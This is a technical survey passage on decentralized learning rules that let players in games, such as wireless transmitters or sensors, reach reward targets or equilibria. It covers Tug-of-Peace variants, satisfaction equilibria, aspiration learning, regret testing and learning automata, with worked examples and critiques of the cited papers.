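A player stuck at its cap can prevent others from meeting their targets. If the targets are 4 and 2.6, both transmitters end at full power and reach only 2.5. If transmitter 1 switched off, transmitter 2 would need a power of only 0.52 to meet its target. Rasti and Sharafat (2011), in *Distributed Uplink Power Control with Soft Removal for Wireless Networks*, describe this problem for the usual target-tracking rule in radio networks, under which every unserved user transmits at maximum power. They propose that some of the unserved users reduce their power.

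*Pilot Distribution Optimization and Power Control in Multi-Cellular Large Scale MIMO Systems* (2016) describes a rule of this kind. Each user calculates the power it would need to reach its target at the current interference. If that power is within the user's cap, the user transmits at that power. Otherwise, it transmits at a power inversely proportional to the one it needs, so the users furthest from their targets lower their power the most.

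Suppose the constant of proportionality makes the rule continuous at the cap. With targets of 4 and 2.6, transmitter 1 then drops to a power of 0.67 and earns 1.79, and transmitter 2 meets its target at a power of 0.87. With targets of 3 each, both settle at a power of 0.88 and earn 2.35. Because the situation is symmetric, both lower their power equally and neither reaches 3, although either one alone could. The rule also requires players to know how reward depends on power, and players with noisy bandit feedback don't know this.

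Deciding which users should leave is hard even with full information. *Gradual removals in cellular PCS with constrained power control and noise* shows that finding the best set of users to remove is NP-complete. According to *Joint power and admission control via p norm minimization deflation* (2013), guaranteeing service to even a fixed fraction of the largest possible number of users is also NP-hard. Practical methods are therefore heuristics. *Resource management in power-controlled cellular wireless networks* proposes one in which users lower their own targets when they sense congestion, and may switch off altogether.

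Another approach is to protect the users who are already served. *Decentralized Admission Control for Power-Controlled Wireless Links* (Stańczak, Kaliszan and Bambos, 2009) analyses a scheme with a growth factor $\delta$ slightly above 1. If $\delta = 1.1$, for example, then in each round every served user sets its power 10 per cent above what it currently needs, and every newcomer raises its power by 10 per cent. No power then rises by more than 10 per cent, and the background noise does not rise, so interference grows by less than 10 per cent, which the served users' margin always covers.

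Caps on power can break this protection. Suppose transmitter 1 is already served with a target of 3, and transmitter 2 arrives with the same target. When transmitter 2's power reaches about 0.5, transmitter 1 is at its cap, but transmitter 2 is still well below its target, at about 1.3. If transmitter 2 keeps raising its power, transmitter 1 loses its service. An earlier version of the scheme therefore forced newcomers to drop out at this point. Stańczak and colleagues give conditions under which the protection holds despite the caps, assuming exact measurements of the signal-to-interference ratio.

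A gatekeeper could also limit how many players enter. In *Gamekeeper* (2024), players arrive and leave at random, and each arrival disturbs play. The gatekeeper observes only that someone has changed an action, not who or how. It adjusts the probability of admitting newcomers and learns, with probability one, to keep the game at equilibrium for at least a chosen share of the time. The method still needs a learning rule that converges when nobody enters or leaves.

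### Sharing the shortfall

Another option is to bring every player as close to their target as possible, rather than serving some fully. *A Characterization of Max-Min SIR-Balanced Power Allocation with Applications* (2009) defines the max-min balanced powers as those that maximise the smallest ratio of reward to target. For targets of 4 and 1, these powers are 1 and 0.37, and the transmitters receive rewards of 3.66 and 0.91, each about 91 per cent of its target. Under the target rule without a signal, only transmitter 1 falls short.

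*Cell-Free Massive MIMO with Nonorthogonal Pilots for Internet of Things* (2020) points out that max-min fairness can greatly reduce the other players' payoffs if one player is badly placed. With equal targets, the two transmitters can both earn 2.5. If transmitter 2's own link is 0.15 instead of 0.5, the best common level falls to 1.05, and transmitter 1 has to reduce its power to 0.42.

Players can learn the best common level from their own rewards in a simpler kind of game, where each picks one of several channels and earns nothing if someone else picks the same one. In Bistritz, Baharav and colleagues (2020), in *My Fair Bandit*, all players keep track of the same trial level $\gamma$ and repeat four phases:

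1. They try channels at random to estimate what each is worth to them.
2. They look for an allocation in which each player has a channel to itself that is worth at least $\gamma$. A player who collides picks again at random from the channels that are good enough for it, and a player who does not collide stays.
3. Players who ended the search in a collision go through all the channels in turn. The others then experience collisions too and learn that the search failed.
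4. They play the best allocation found recently.

After a success, the players raise $\gamma$. They occasionally reset it to zero because they might otherwise keep searching for a level that does not exist. Regret here is the total amount by which the worst-off player's reward falls below the best common level. Over $T$ rounds it grows only slightly faster than $\log T$, and no rule can make it grow more slowly than $\log T$.

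The random search in the second phase may take time exponential in the number of players. *Near-Optimal Privacy-Preserving Learning for Max-Min Fair Multi-Agent Bandits* (Leshem, 2023) replaces it with bisection. The players test whether a level is feasible by running an auction, communicating only through collisions, and then narrow the range of possible levels. With $N$ players and $N$ channels, the regret grows as $N^3$ and, again, slightly faster than $\log T$.

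*One for All and All for One* (2021) proves that regret can even stay bounded if the players know that some allocation meets their targets. Leshem considers this assumption strong and not always practical.

Taking turns can make more targets feasible. *Queue Up Your Regrets* (Bistritz and Bambos, 2022) gives the example of two players who each earn 1 by using a resource alone and nothing otherwise. No fixed joint action gives both of them a positive reward, but if they alternate, each earns 1/2 on average. In the game of the two transmitters, alternating at full power gives an average of 2.5 each, the same as transmitting together. Alternating would be better if interference were twice as strong, because it would still earn 2.5 each, while transmitting together would earn only 1.67. In Bistritz and Bambos's method, each player's shortfall accumulates like a queue, and the players favour joint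 actions that help those with the longest queues. This requires them to exchange numbers in every round.

Liu and Fang (2024), in *Decentralized Scheduling with QoS Constraints*, avoid this exchange in games with collisions. Their players coordinate turns by using the round number as a common random seed. The result depends on the capacity margin, the largest amount by which some schedule could raise every player's average reward above its target. If the margin is positive and the players know it, their total shortfall stays bounded. If they do not know it, the shortfall grows at most as $\log T$. If the margin is negative, someone's shortfall must keep growing. Random fluctuations cause the same growth when the margin is exactly zero.

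### Moving to another game

If there are two channels, the transmitters with targets of 3 can each use a separate channel, where a power of 0.6 is enough. Chandak and colleagues study the general version, with $N$ players and $K$ games. Each player is in one game at a time, and its reward depends only on the actions of the players in that game. It does not know who the other players in its game are or what it would earn in another game. The players have to find both an assignment to games that makes all the targets feasible and actions that meet those targets.

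The Meta Tug-of-Peace rule works as follows.

1. Each player starts in a random game with an action of zero.
2. In each round it plays its action, observes its noisy reward and adjusts the action by the target rule.
3. A player whose action reaches its cap sends two one-bit signals. The signal $s$ goes to the players in its own game and the signal $r$ to all players in all games.
4. Everyone who receives $r$ returns their action to zero.
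5. Players who received $s$ each switch games with probability $\rho$. Players who received only $r$ switch with a lower probability $\varphi$. A player who switches is equally likely to join any of the other games.

Suppose the two transmitters start on the same channel and $\rho = 0.2$. They both climb to the cap and send their signals. With probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, exactly one of them switches, and both can then reach their targets. If neither or both switch, they still share a channel and have to repeat the climb.

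Players in games without problems are worse off for this, because $r$ interrupts their service and may send them to another game. Chandak and colleagues need every player to have some chance of switching, since the players in the overcrowded game may not be able to solve the problem alone. For example, if every other game is full, several groups may have to rearrange themselves to reach a workable assignment.

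### Why a workable assignment eventually holds

Chandak and colleagues prove that if at least one assignment makes the targets feasible with a little to spare, then with probability one the players switch only finitely many times and their actions converge to a point where everyone earns at least its target. This holds for any $\rho$ and $\varphi$ strictly between 0 and 1. The theorem does not specify which workable assignment the players find, or guarantee that their actions will be the smallest possible.

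The proof is by contradiction. If the players switched forever, a workable assignment would come up infinitely often, because after every signal each of the $K^N$ assignments has at least some fixed positive probability of coming next. The players would start again from zero each time, and as in a single game, noise can spoil only finitely many such attempts. Some attempt would therefore succeed, and the switching would stop.

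Play cannot settle in an unworkable assignment either. If no player reached a cap, the actions would converge to a point where every player earns its target, but an unworkable assignment has no such point.

### How long the search may take

The theorem gives no rate. With 100 players and ten games, there are $10^{100}$ assignments. If $\rho = 0.2$ and $\varphi = 0.1$, the proof's lower bound on the probability of any particular assignment is smaller than $10^{-190}$. In practice, the time needed depends on how many assignments work and how quickly the players can reject the others.

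Each rejection takes longer than the last because the steps shrink. The table shows about how many rounds the two transmitters with targets of 3 need to complete a given number of failed attempts on the same channel, calculated from the averaged movement.

| Failed attempts | Steps of $1/(t+100)$ | Steps of $0.1/t^{0.6}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 40 |
| 5 | 7,800 | 1,400 |
| 10 | 620,000 | 7,600 |
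| 20 | 3.8 billion | 42,000 |

The number of rounds grows exponentially in the number of failures if the step sizes are of order $1/t$, but only as the number of failures to the power 2.5 if they are of order $t^{-0.6}$. Both step sizes satisfy the theorem's conditions, but order $1/t$ is a poor choice if the players may have to try many assignments.

In a related problem, one can bound the search time. Duffy, Bordenave and Leith (2011), in *Decentralized Constraint Satisfaction*, study devices that choose among $D$ channels and learn only whether their current choice satisfies them. They prove that their rule finds an assignment that satisfies everyone, if there is one, and that with probability at least $1 - \epsilon$ it takes fewer than

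$$N \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{N(N+1)}{2}\,\log\tfrac{1}{\gamma}\Big)\log\tfrac{1}{\epsilon}$$

rounds, where $\gamma$ depends on $D$ and the rule's settings. They tested the rule on the locations of 81 wireless access points in Manhattan, with 11 channels and limits on how close together neighbouring devices' channels may be. For this case the bound exceeds $10^{6700}$ rounds. In 12,000 runs, the median was 21 rounds, and 95 per cent of runs finished within 98. A worst-case bound like this therefore says little about typical search times. Duffy and colleagues' devices also find out in a single round whether a choice works, whereas Meta Tug-of-Peace has to wait for someone to climb to a cap.

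Players who can use several channels at once may need less searching. *A Distributed Power Control and Transmission Rate Allocation Algorithm over Multiple Channels* (2011) lets each transmitter divide its target among the channels and adjust the division as it learns about their conditions. A transmitter can then meet some targets that it could not meet on any single channel.

### Simulations with one channel

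Chandak and colleagues first simulated 50 transmitters on one channel, each with a target of 0.1 and Gaussian noise in its measurements. Tug-of-Peace brought all of them to their targets, with and without the signal. Gradient play converged to a point where some transmitters fell below their targets. The noise prevented Foschini and Miljanic's 1993 rule from converging. The 2007 rule of Zhang, Wong and colleagues converged only when the noise was added to the inverse of the reward, as that rule assumes. In a smaller test, four transmitters with different targets between 0.8 and 1.2 all reached them.

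Chandak and colleagues report that no joint action gives each of 40 players 0.16, each of 50 players 0.13, or each of 60 players 0.11. With targets of 0.1, groups of 40 and 50 players converged almost immediately, but convergence took much longer when targets were close to the limit of feasibility.

These limits do not quite fit the link strengths the paper describes. The paper draws each player's own link uniformly between 0.2 and 0.8 and each interfering link between 0 and 0.2. For 50 players, the highest common reward would then typically be about 0.09, below the target the simulated players reached, so the simulated interference was probably weaker than described. This doesn't affect the comparison between the rules, because they were all tested on the same links.

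### Simulations with several games

In the next simulation, 100 transmitters with targets of 0.6 chose among ten channels. Rewards fell back to zero several times in the early rounds as players switched, then rose to the targets and stayed there. Of three pairs of switching probabilities, $\rho = 0.2$ and $\varphi = 0.1$ worked best.

A short calculation suggests why. Suppose one channel with ten players sends the signal. The table shows what happens on average.

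| $\rho$ and $\varphi$ | Players who leave the channel | Players who join it | Players who switch in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 and 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 and 0.1 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 6 | 5 | 51 |

The lowest probabilities hardly change anything. Like the middle pair, the highest probabilities remove one player from the channel on average, but they also reshuffle half of all players, which destroys most of what was already working.

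In the paper's second application, 100 agents divide themselves among ten tasks and share the value of each task, like the robots in the previous section. Here each agent's effort, from 0 to 10, is weighted by its proficiency, from 100 to 200. Each agent has a target of 0.8. About 90 per cent of 500 runs converged by round 25,000 and 99 per cent by round 100,000.

The number of possible assignments is again $10^{100}$, but many of them meet the target. By the paper's formula, eleven agents on one task can always earn 0.8 each. Twelve can do so only if none of them has a proficiency below about 123, because the effort they need would otherwise exceed 10. About one in a thousand assignments has at most eleven agents on every task.

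The rule nevertheless does much better than drawing assignments at random. An agent's shortfall is at most 0.8, so without noise its steps must add up to at least 12.5 before it reaches the cap of 10. With steps of $10/(t+1)^{0.6}$, which did well in the paper's tests, at most about 110 attempts fit into 25,000 rounds. If each attempt were a fresh random draw, only about 11 per cent of runs would find a workable assignment in that time. Meta Tug-of-Peace keeps most agents where they are, so it can build on an assignment that almost works.

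Step size mattered more here than the switching probabilities. With steps a tenth as large, agents stayed longer in unworkable assignments before any of them reached a cap. Steps five times as large brought no clear improvement, because agents also reached their caps in workable assignments before their actions could settle.

Chandak and colleagues compared Meta Tug-of-Peace with two alternatives that redraw the assignment at fixed intervals whenever someone is below target. In the first, agents chose actions with the target rule. Some runs converged, but far fewer than under Meta Tug-of-Peace, even with the best intervals they tried. In the second, agents used gradient play and never all met their targets at the same time.

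### Sensors with several rest points

The last simulation again uses a single game, in which ten sensors relay each other's data over a random network. Each sensor has a target of 0.15 and chooses how often to be off. This game has many rest points, including some at the caps, so it tests whether Tug-of-Peace finds the minimal target point.

With large early steps of $1/(t+1)^{0.6}$, one sensor hit its cap twice, causing two resets before play settled. With steps of $1/(t+100)$, the sensors climbed slowly and directly to the same point. The version without the signal also reached that point, and with larger early steps it swung more at first but arrived sooner. Chandak and colleagues also varied the noise and tried steps that shrink very slowly. Every run still ended at the minimal target point, which is more than their theorems guarantee.

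A sensor's stated reward is $0.8\sqrt{P} - 0.8 + 0.7x$, where $x$ is the share of time it is off and $P$ is the probability that its data arrive. If its data can arrive only while it is on, $P$ is at most $1 - x$ and the reward never exceeds 0.13, so a target of 0.15 could not be met. The simulation must therefore have measured $P$ in some other way, perhaps only over the times when the sensor was on.

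Two gradient methods failed in this game. In one, each sensor followed the slope of its own reward, and in the other, each followed the slope of everyone's total reward. Both methods left at least one sensor far below its target, and most sensors ended up always on or always off. The second method failed even though all the sensors were trying to raise the same total, because that total can be high while some sensors miss their targets.

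## Keeping an action while it satisfies, and searching when it does not

Tug-of-Peace moves an action up or down in small steps, so it does not suit a player choosing among a few unordered options, such as radio channels. That player can instead keep its action while its reward meets a benchmark, and otherwise try another. Such rules search at random, so Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem about deterministic uncoupled rules does not apply to them.

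### A fixed threshold

In *Quality-Of-Service Provisioning in Decentralized Networks*, Perlaza, Tembine and colleagues (2011) study players who each want a reward of at least some threshold and do not care how far they exceed it. A joint action that satisfies every player at once is a satisfaction equilibrium. Under their rule, a satisfied player repeats its action, and an unsatisfied player draws a new one at random, with every action having some chance of being drawn. Each player needs only one bit of feedback per round, indicating whether it met its threshold.

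In the earlier coordination game, both players earn 2 at (A, A), 1 at (B, B) and nothing otherwise. Suppose unsatisfied players draw A or B with equal probability.

| Thresholds (row, column) | Satisfaction equilibria | What happens from a random start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | (A, A) and (B, B) | Play stops at either with equal probability, after 1 more round on average |
| 2 and 1 | (A, A) | Play stops there after 5 more rounds on average |
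| 3 and 1 | None | The row player redraws in every round, the column player in half of them |

In the last case, only the row player's threshold is infeasible, but the column player cannot settle either, because every match it finds lasts only until the row player's next draw. Both earn 0.75 on average, less than at the worse equilibrium. By contrast, a transmitter with an infeasible target stays at its cap, so the others can adjust to it.

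### Searches that never end

Play can also fail to stop even when all thresholds are feasible. Some actions satisfy a player whatever the others do, and a player that finds one never switches. If that action leaves another player with no way to meet its threshold, the other player searches forever. Perlaza and colleagues simulated two transmitters with 32 power levels each, and in about 30 per cent of runs one of them got stuck at such a level. Of the runs that reached an equilibrium, 80 per cent did so in fewer than 20 rounds.

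They also state that play reaches a satisfaction equilibrium in finite time if one exists and every player always has some satisfying reply to the others' actions. The proof argues that random draws eventually produce every joint action. It overlooks that satisfied players do not draw. In the following game, 1 means satisfied and 0 unsatisfied:

| | Heads | Tails | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
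| **Tails** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **Edge** | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

Each player always has a satisfying reply, and (Edge, Edge) satisfies both. In every other cell, exactly one player is unsatisfied, and that player can never reach (Edge, Edge) by switching alone. At (Heads, Edge), for example, the row player would have to switch to Edge, but it is satisfied and so keeps playing Heads. The players therefore reach the equilibrium only if they start there, which happens one time in nine.

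### Aspirations and cooperation

A player may not know what threshold to set. Ray, Karandikar and colleagues (1998) let two players learn it from experience. Each player adjusts its threshold, called an aspiration level, towards the rewards it receives. A player whose reward falls below its aspiration level may switch to its other action, with a probability that depends on the shortfall. Small random shocks occasionally disturb the aspiration levels. If these levels adjust slowly and shocks are rare, players in a prisoner's dilemma end up cooperating most of the time.

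Tanabe and Masuda (2012), in *Evolution of cooperation facilitated by reinforcement learning with adaptive aspiration levels*, use a related rule that shows why. In their prisoner's dilemma, both players earn 4 if they cooperate and 2 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. Suppose first that aspirations are fixed and a dissatisfied player always switches. Two players who start by defecting will keep defecting if their aspirations are below 2. If their aspirations are between 2 and 4, they both switch to cooperation and stay there. If their aspirations are above 4, mutual cooperation doesn't satisfy them either, so they alternate between both defecting and both cooperating.

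Now let each aspiration move a tenth of the way towards the latest reward, and start both just below 2, where mutual defection has taken them. Player 1 then cooperates once by mistake:

| Round | Actions | Rewards | Aspirations afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperate (by mistake), defect | 0, 5 | 1.80, 2.30 |
| 2 | Defect, defect | 2, 2 | 1.82, 2.27 |
| 3 | Defect, cooperate | 5, 0 | 2.14, 2.04 |
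| 4 | Defect, defect | 2, 2 | 2.12, 2.04 |
| 5 | Cooperate, cooperate | 4, 4 | 2.31, 2.23 |

The two lucky rewards of 5 have lifted both aspirations above 2, so mutual defection no longer satisfies either player. From round 5 on, both cooperate, and their aspirations climb towards 4. Both aspirations end up above 2 only if they move less than about 18 per cent of the way towards the latest reward each round, because otherwise the rewards of 0 pull them down too far.

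A mistake during cooperation has no lasting effect. The player who defects earns 5 and is satisfied, so it keeps defecting, but its partner is dissatisfied and defects too. Both then earn 2, are dissatisfied, and return to cooperation. Mutual cooperation isn't a Nash equilibrium of the single-round game, but a defector gains for only one round.

*Aspiration Learning in Coordination Games* (Chasparis, Arapostathis and Shamma, 2011) extends the approach to many players. In a class of coordination games, if aspirations adjust slowly enough, the players spend arbitrarily close to all of their time at the outcome that is best for everyone. When players compete on equal terms for a shared resource, they take turns and succeed equally often in the long run.

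### Regret testing

To recognise a Nash equilibrium, a player has to compare its reward with what its other actions would earn. Foster and Young (2006), in *Regret testing*, have players do this by sampling:

1. Each player draws a mixed strategy at random and uses it for a long period. In a small share of the rounds, it tries a random action instead.
2. At the end of the period, it compares the average reward of each action it tried with its average reward in the other rounds.
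3. If some action did better by more than a set tolerance, the player draws a completely new mixed strategy. Otherwise it keeps the old one.

In matching pennies with a tolerance of 0.1, only about 1 per cent of strategy pairs pass both players' tests. In these pairs, both players show heads with a probability between roughly 0.45 and 0.55. The players find such a pair after about a hundred periods and keep it until a test gives a false alarm. Unlike regularised learning, regret testing can hold players near the game's equilibrium, because a player who passes the test does not adjust its strategy.

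### Better replies and weakly acyclic games

A pure equilibrium is easier to find when players can reach it one improvement at a time. An improvement path is a sequence of joint actions in which, at each step, one player changes its action and increases its own payoff. A game is weakly acyclic if, from every joint action that is not a pure Nash equilibrium, some improvement path leads to one. All finite potential games are weakly acyclic.

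Chasparis (2025), in *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements*, gives the example of programs that choose among processor cores. Programs on the same core share its speed, so a program that moves to gain speed moves to a less loaded core, and such moves must eventually stop. With ten identical cores, the busiest core at any pure equilibrium carries at most 1.82 times the load of the busiest core under the best possible allocation.

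Some improvement paths in a weakly acyclic game may still go round in circles. Matching pennies with a third action C shows this:

| | Heads | Tails | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 1, $s$ |
| **Tails** | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 1, $s$ |
| **C** | $s$, 1 | $s$, 1 | 4, 4 |

The only pure equilibrium is (C, C). If $s = 2$, a player who is losing at heads and tails gains most by switching sides, which continues the usual cycle. That player also gains by switching to C, and the other player then gains by doing the same, so the game is weakly acyclic. If $s = 0.5$, the losing player no longer gains by switching to C, and no improvement path leaves the cycle.

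Young (2016) describes simple experimentation, a rule for weakly acyclic games. Each player has a benchmark action and a benchmark reward, and with a small probability $\varepsilon$ per round it tries a random action. If the experiment gives a higher reward than the benchmark, the player adopts the new action and reward. If not, it returns to its old action. A player who doesn't experiment takes its latest reward as its new benchmark reward. In the game with $s = 2$, players who start at heads and tails need six improvements on average to reach (C, C), where no player can raise its reward by experimenting alone. Reaching (C, C) takes about $9/\varepsilon$ rounds, or 900 rounds for $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

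### Four moods

With $s = 0.5$, players who accept only improvements keep going round the cycle. To escape, someone has to search without first finding anything better. In Young (2009), in *Learning by trial and error*, a player does this when its reward falls through no action of its own. Besides its benchmarks, each player has a mood. The table gives the new mood of a player who has just repeated its benchmark action:

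| Mood | Reward above benchmark | Reward equal to benchmark | Reward below benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Hopeful | Content | Watchful |
| Hopeful | Content, with a higher benchmark | Content | Watchful |
| Watchful | Hopeful | Content | Discontent |

Only content players experiment, and they adopt a new action only if it gives a higher payoff. A discontent player tries actions at random until it accepts one, and it is more likely to accept an action with a higher payoff. The hopeful and watchful moods keep a player from reacting to a change that lasts only one round, which is usually caused by another player's failed experiment.

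Suppose both players show heads in the game with $s = 0.5$, and the column player successfully tries tails. The row player's reward drops from 3 to 1. The row player becomes watchful, then discontent, and starts drawing actions at random. Its draws lower the column player's reward, which can make that player discontent too. When both are drawing at random, they hit (C, C) one time in nine, and once they have accepted it, neither can raise its reward by experimenting alone.

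### Reaching the highest total reward

The equilibrium that players find this way may not be good for them. *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning* (Marden, Young and Pao, 2011) uses two moods, content and discontent, to lead players to the joint action with the highest total reward, whether or not it is an equilibrium. Rewards must lie between 0 and 1. A content player experiments with probability $\varepsilon^c$, where $c$ is at least the number of players. If its action or reward differs from its benchmark action and reward, it accepts the new pair as its benchmark and stays content with probability $\varepsilon^{1-u}$, where $u$ is the new reward. Otherwise it becomes discontent. A discontent player picks an action at random and becomes content with probability $\varepsilon^{1-u}$, taking that action and its reward as the new benchmark.

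The chance that all $n$ players accept a joint action is therefore of order

$$\prod_{i=1}^n \varepsilon^{1-u_i} = \varepsilon^{\,n - (u_1 + \dots + u_n)},$$

which is largest where the total reward is highest. An accepted joint action lasts equally long whatever it pays, because a single experiment is usually enough to end it. The players consequently spend most of their time at the best one.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, with all rewards divided by 10, the two players' rewards total 0.8 under mutual cooperation, 0.5 under one-sided defection and 0.4 under mutual defection. When the players are content, they cooperate about 76 per cent of the time for $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and about 96 per cent for $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$.

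The rules reach different outcomes and offer different kinds of guarantee:

| Rule | Games | Outcome | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed thresholds (Perlaza and colleagues) | Games with a satisfaction equilibrium that the search can reach | Every player meets its threshold | For good |
| Aspiration learning (Ray and colleagues) | Two players with two actions each, including the prisoner's dilemma | Mutual cooperation in that game | Most of the time |
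| Regret testing (Foster and Young) | Any finite two-player game | Strategies close to a Nash equilibrium | Most of the time |
| Simple experimentation (Young) | Weakly acyclic games | A pure Nash equilibrium | Most of the time |
| Four moods (Young) | Games with generic payoffs and a pure Nash equilibrium | A pure Nash equilibrium | Most of the time |
| Two moods (Marden and colleagues) | Interdependent games with generic payoffs | The highest total reward | Most of the time |

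"Most of the time" means a share of time that approaches 1 as experiments become rarer and, in regret testing, as tests become more accurate. With any fixed settings, the players keep leaving the outcome. Germano and Lugosi's *Global Nash convergence of Foster and Young's regret testing* modifies regret testing so that the players' strategies instead converge to a Nash equilibrium with probability one in generic finite games with any number of players.

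Gordon (2026), in *Pareto Optimality Without Communication*, highlights the interdependence condition in the last row, which requires that every group of players be affected by at least one player outside it. Without this condition, dissatisfaction in one part of the game could not set off a search in the rest.

### How long players wait

Settings that make good outcomes last longer also prolong bad ones. Under the two-mood rule with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $c = 2$, two players who have accepted mutual defection stay there for about 500,000 rounds on average. Lowering $\varepsilon$ to $10^{-6}$ raises the share of cooperation from 76 to 96 per cent, but it makes every wait a million times longer, so the players stay in mutual defection for about 500 billion rounds on average.

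The number of players matters even more. If ten players with five actions each choose at random, they play a given joint action about once in ten million rounds. Better rules cannot always avoid such long waits. Hart and Mansour proved that when players initially know only their own payoffs, the time to reach a Nash equilibrium can grow exponentially with the number of players. Babichenko proved the same for reaching efficient outcomes that give each player at least what it could secure alone. These are worst-case results, and learning can be much faster in a game with short improvement paths, such as the one with $s = 2$.

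Signals between players may help. In *Achieving Pareto Optimality In Games Via Single-bit Feedback* (2025), each player sends one bit per round to indicate whether it is satisfied. Play converges to the optimal outcome in any finite game, and expected regret grows as $\log T$ over $T$ rounds. A logarithmic bound can still contain a factor that grows quickly with the number of players.

### What noise does to a sharp comparison

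A small measurement error can turn a satisfied player into an unsatisfied one. In the coordination game with thresholds of 1 and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, each player measures less than 1 in 16 per cent of rounds at (A, A), where the true reward is 2, and in half of rounds at (B, B), where it is 1. The players therefore never settle permanently, and the guarantee that they will no longer holds. They spend about 54 per cent of rounds at (A, A), 17 per cent at (B, B) and the rest mismatched. They are at (A, A) more often because its reward exceeds the threshold by a larger margin.

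The four-mood rule is more fragile because it has no margin. With continuous noise, a reward almost never equals the benchmark, and at least half of all rewards fall below it. A player becomes discontent after two low rewards in a row, which takes at most six rounds on average, even if nobody has changed anything.

Players can restore the comparison by averaging over several rounds and reacting only to a clear difference. Suppose a player knows its benchmark exactly and reacts when its average reward is more than 0.5 below it. With the same errors as before, false alarms occur this often:

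| Rounds in each average | Chance of a false alarm per average | Rounds between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 3 |
| 10 | 5.7% | 180 |
| 25 | 0.6% | 4,000 |
| 50 | 0.02% | 250,000 |
| 100 | 0.00003% | 350 million |

False alarms must be rarer than experiments, or they would determine play instead. Their probability falls exponentially with sample length, so the length only has to grow as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. In this example, about 55 rounds are enough for $\varepsilon = 0.001$.

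The harder problem is keeping the other players' actions fixed during the sample, since otherwise the average mixes rewards from several joint actions. Chasparis (2018), in *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata*, notes that an earlier benchmark rule copes with noise through long exploration phases. The players need some coordination to synchronise these phases.

### Automata with a slow aspiration

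Chasparis avoids synchronised phases by replacing the sharp switch with a gradual one. The work first appeared in two parts in November 2025, and a revision of August 2026 contains the whole analysis. Each player has a mixed strategy $x$ and an aspiration level $\rho$. It draws an action from $x$, or trembles and picks one uniformly with probability $\lambda$. After taking action $a$ and measuring reward $y$, it makes two updates:

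$$x_a \leftarrow x_a + \gamma\,\phi\,(1 - x_a), \qquad \rho \leftarrow \rho + \gamma\nu\,(y - \rho).$$

The first update is that of the older learning automata, except that $\phi$ replaces the reward. The value of $\phi$ depends on both the reward and the aspiration:

$$\phi = \begin{cases} y & \text{if } y \ge \rho, \\ \max\{h,\; y - \zeta(\rho - y)\} & \text{if } y < \rho. \end{cases}$$

The constant $h$ is small and $\zeta$ may be large, so a disappointing action gains very little probability.

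The paper's simulations use a stag hunt, in which A pays well only if both players choose it:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 5, 5 | 1, 3 |
| **B** | 3, 1 | 4, 4 |

The settings are $\gamma = \nu = 0.06$, $h = \lambda = 0.04$ and $\zeta = 30$. Suppose both players have settled on B, with aspirations of 4, and one trembles to A. That player earns 1, so $\phi$ is 0.04 and its probability of playing A rises from 0 to only 0.0024. Under the older rule, it would rise to 0.06. If both players tremble to A together, they earn 5, and each player's probability of playing A rises to 0.3.

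The aspiration has to change more slowly than the strategy, so its step contains the extra factor $\nu$. If the aspiration adapted quickly, the player would soon get used to a low reward and start to reinforce the bad action. With these settings, the aspiration moves only 0.36 per cent of the way towards the reward each round, so a player who kept choosing A against B would need about 1,260 rounds before its aspiration fell far enough for $\phi$ to rise above 0.04. In the 2018 version, which Chasparis analysed without noise and only for coordination games, the aspiration moved faster than the strategy.

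Slow updates also filter out noise. Suppose both players have settled on A and measurement errors are uniform between −0.1 and 0.1. The aspiration fluctuates around 5 with a standard deviation of only about 0.0025. Half of the measured rewards still fall below it, and $\phi$ varies between about 1.9 and 5.1. But $\phi$ stays positive, so a low measurement only makes A gain probability more slowly. Chasparis points out that a single reward cannot abruptly change the behaviour of a player who acts through a mixed strategy.

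The main theorem covers weakly acyclic games with positive rewards in which a player always loses by moving play away from the set of pure equilibria. Play concentrates on pure Nash equilibria as trembling vanishes and then $\gamma$, $h$ and the noise bound go to zero. The players do not need to communicate. Because the noise bound must also shrink, the theorem gives no guarantee for any fixed level of noise.

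The proof compares how easily players enter and leave an equilibrium. Leaving requires a tremble to a worse action, which then has to take hold although each use adds little to its probability. The chance that a player repeats a new action for ever after trying it once is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{\infty}\big[1 - (1-\gamma\phi)^t\big] \approx \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\pi^2}{6\gamma\phi}\Big),$$

up to a factor that matters less as $\gamma\phi$ shrinks. With $\phi = h$ this is vanishingly small. Better replies have a much larger $\phi$, so players follow improvement paths to an equilibrium far more often than they leave one.

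For better replies, Chasparis uses the same formula with $\phi$ equal to the new reward. This underestimates their chances, because it counts only players who never go back to their old action. A player who does go back can still adopt the better one later. For small steps, the chance of adopting it is at least the positive solution $z$ of

$$1 - z = e^{-(u'/u)\,z},$$

where $u$ is the old reward and $u'$ the new one. If the reward rises from 3 to 5, then $z$ is 0.68, whereas the product above is only 0.04 for $\gamma = 0.06$ and goes to zero with the step size. Improvements should therefore take hold much sooner than the paper's formula suggests. This supports the theorem, since it makes equilibria easier to reach. But the paper also uses the formula to predict which of several equilibria prevails, by adding up $1/u'$ along improvement paths, and that prediction is less secure.

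In the stag hunt, the simulations matched the prediction of (A, A). The share of time at (A, A) approached 1 as runs got longer, with and without noise, whereas the older automata rarely played it. The players probably got there by trembling to A in the same round, which differs from the route the theorem describes. The theorem lets trembling vanish first, so only one player trembles at a time, and with these settings the chance that a lone tremble from (B, B) takes hold is below $10^{-200}$. But with $\lambda = 0.04$, both players tremble to A in the same round about once in 2,500 rounds. By a rough calculation, one in eight of these joint trembles takes hold, so the players leave (B, B) after about 20,000 rounds. A joint tremble from (A, A) to B hardly ever takes hold, because it gives a payoff of 4 to players with an aspiration of 5.
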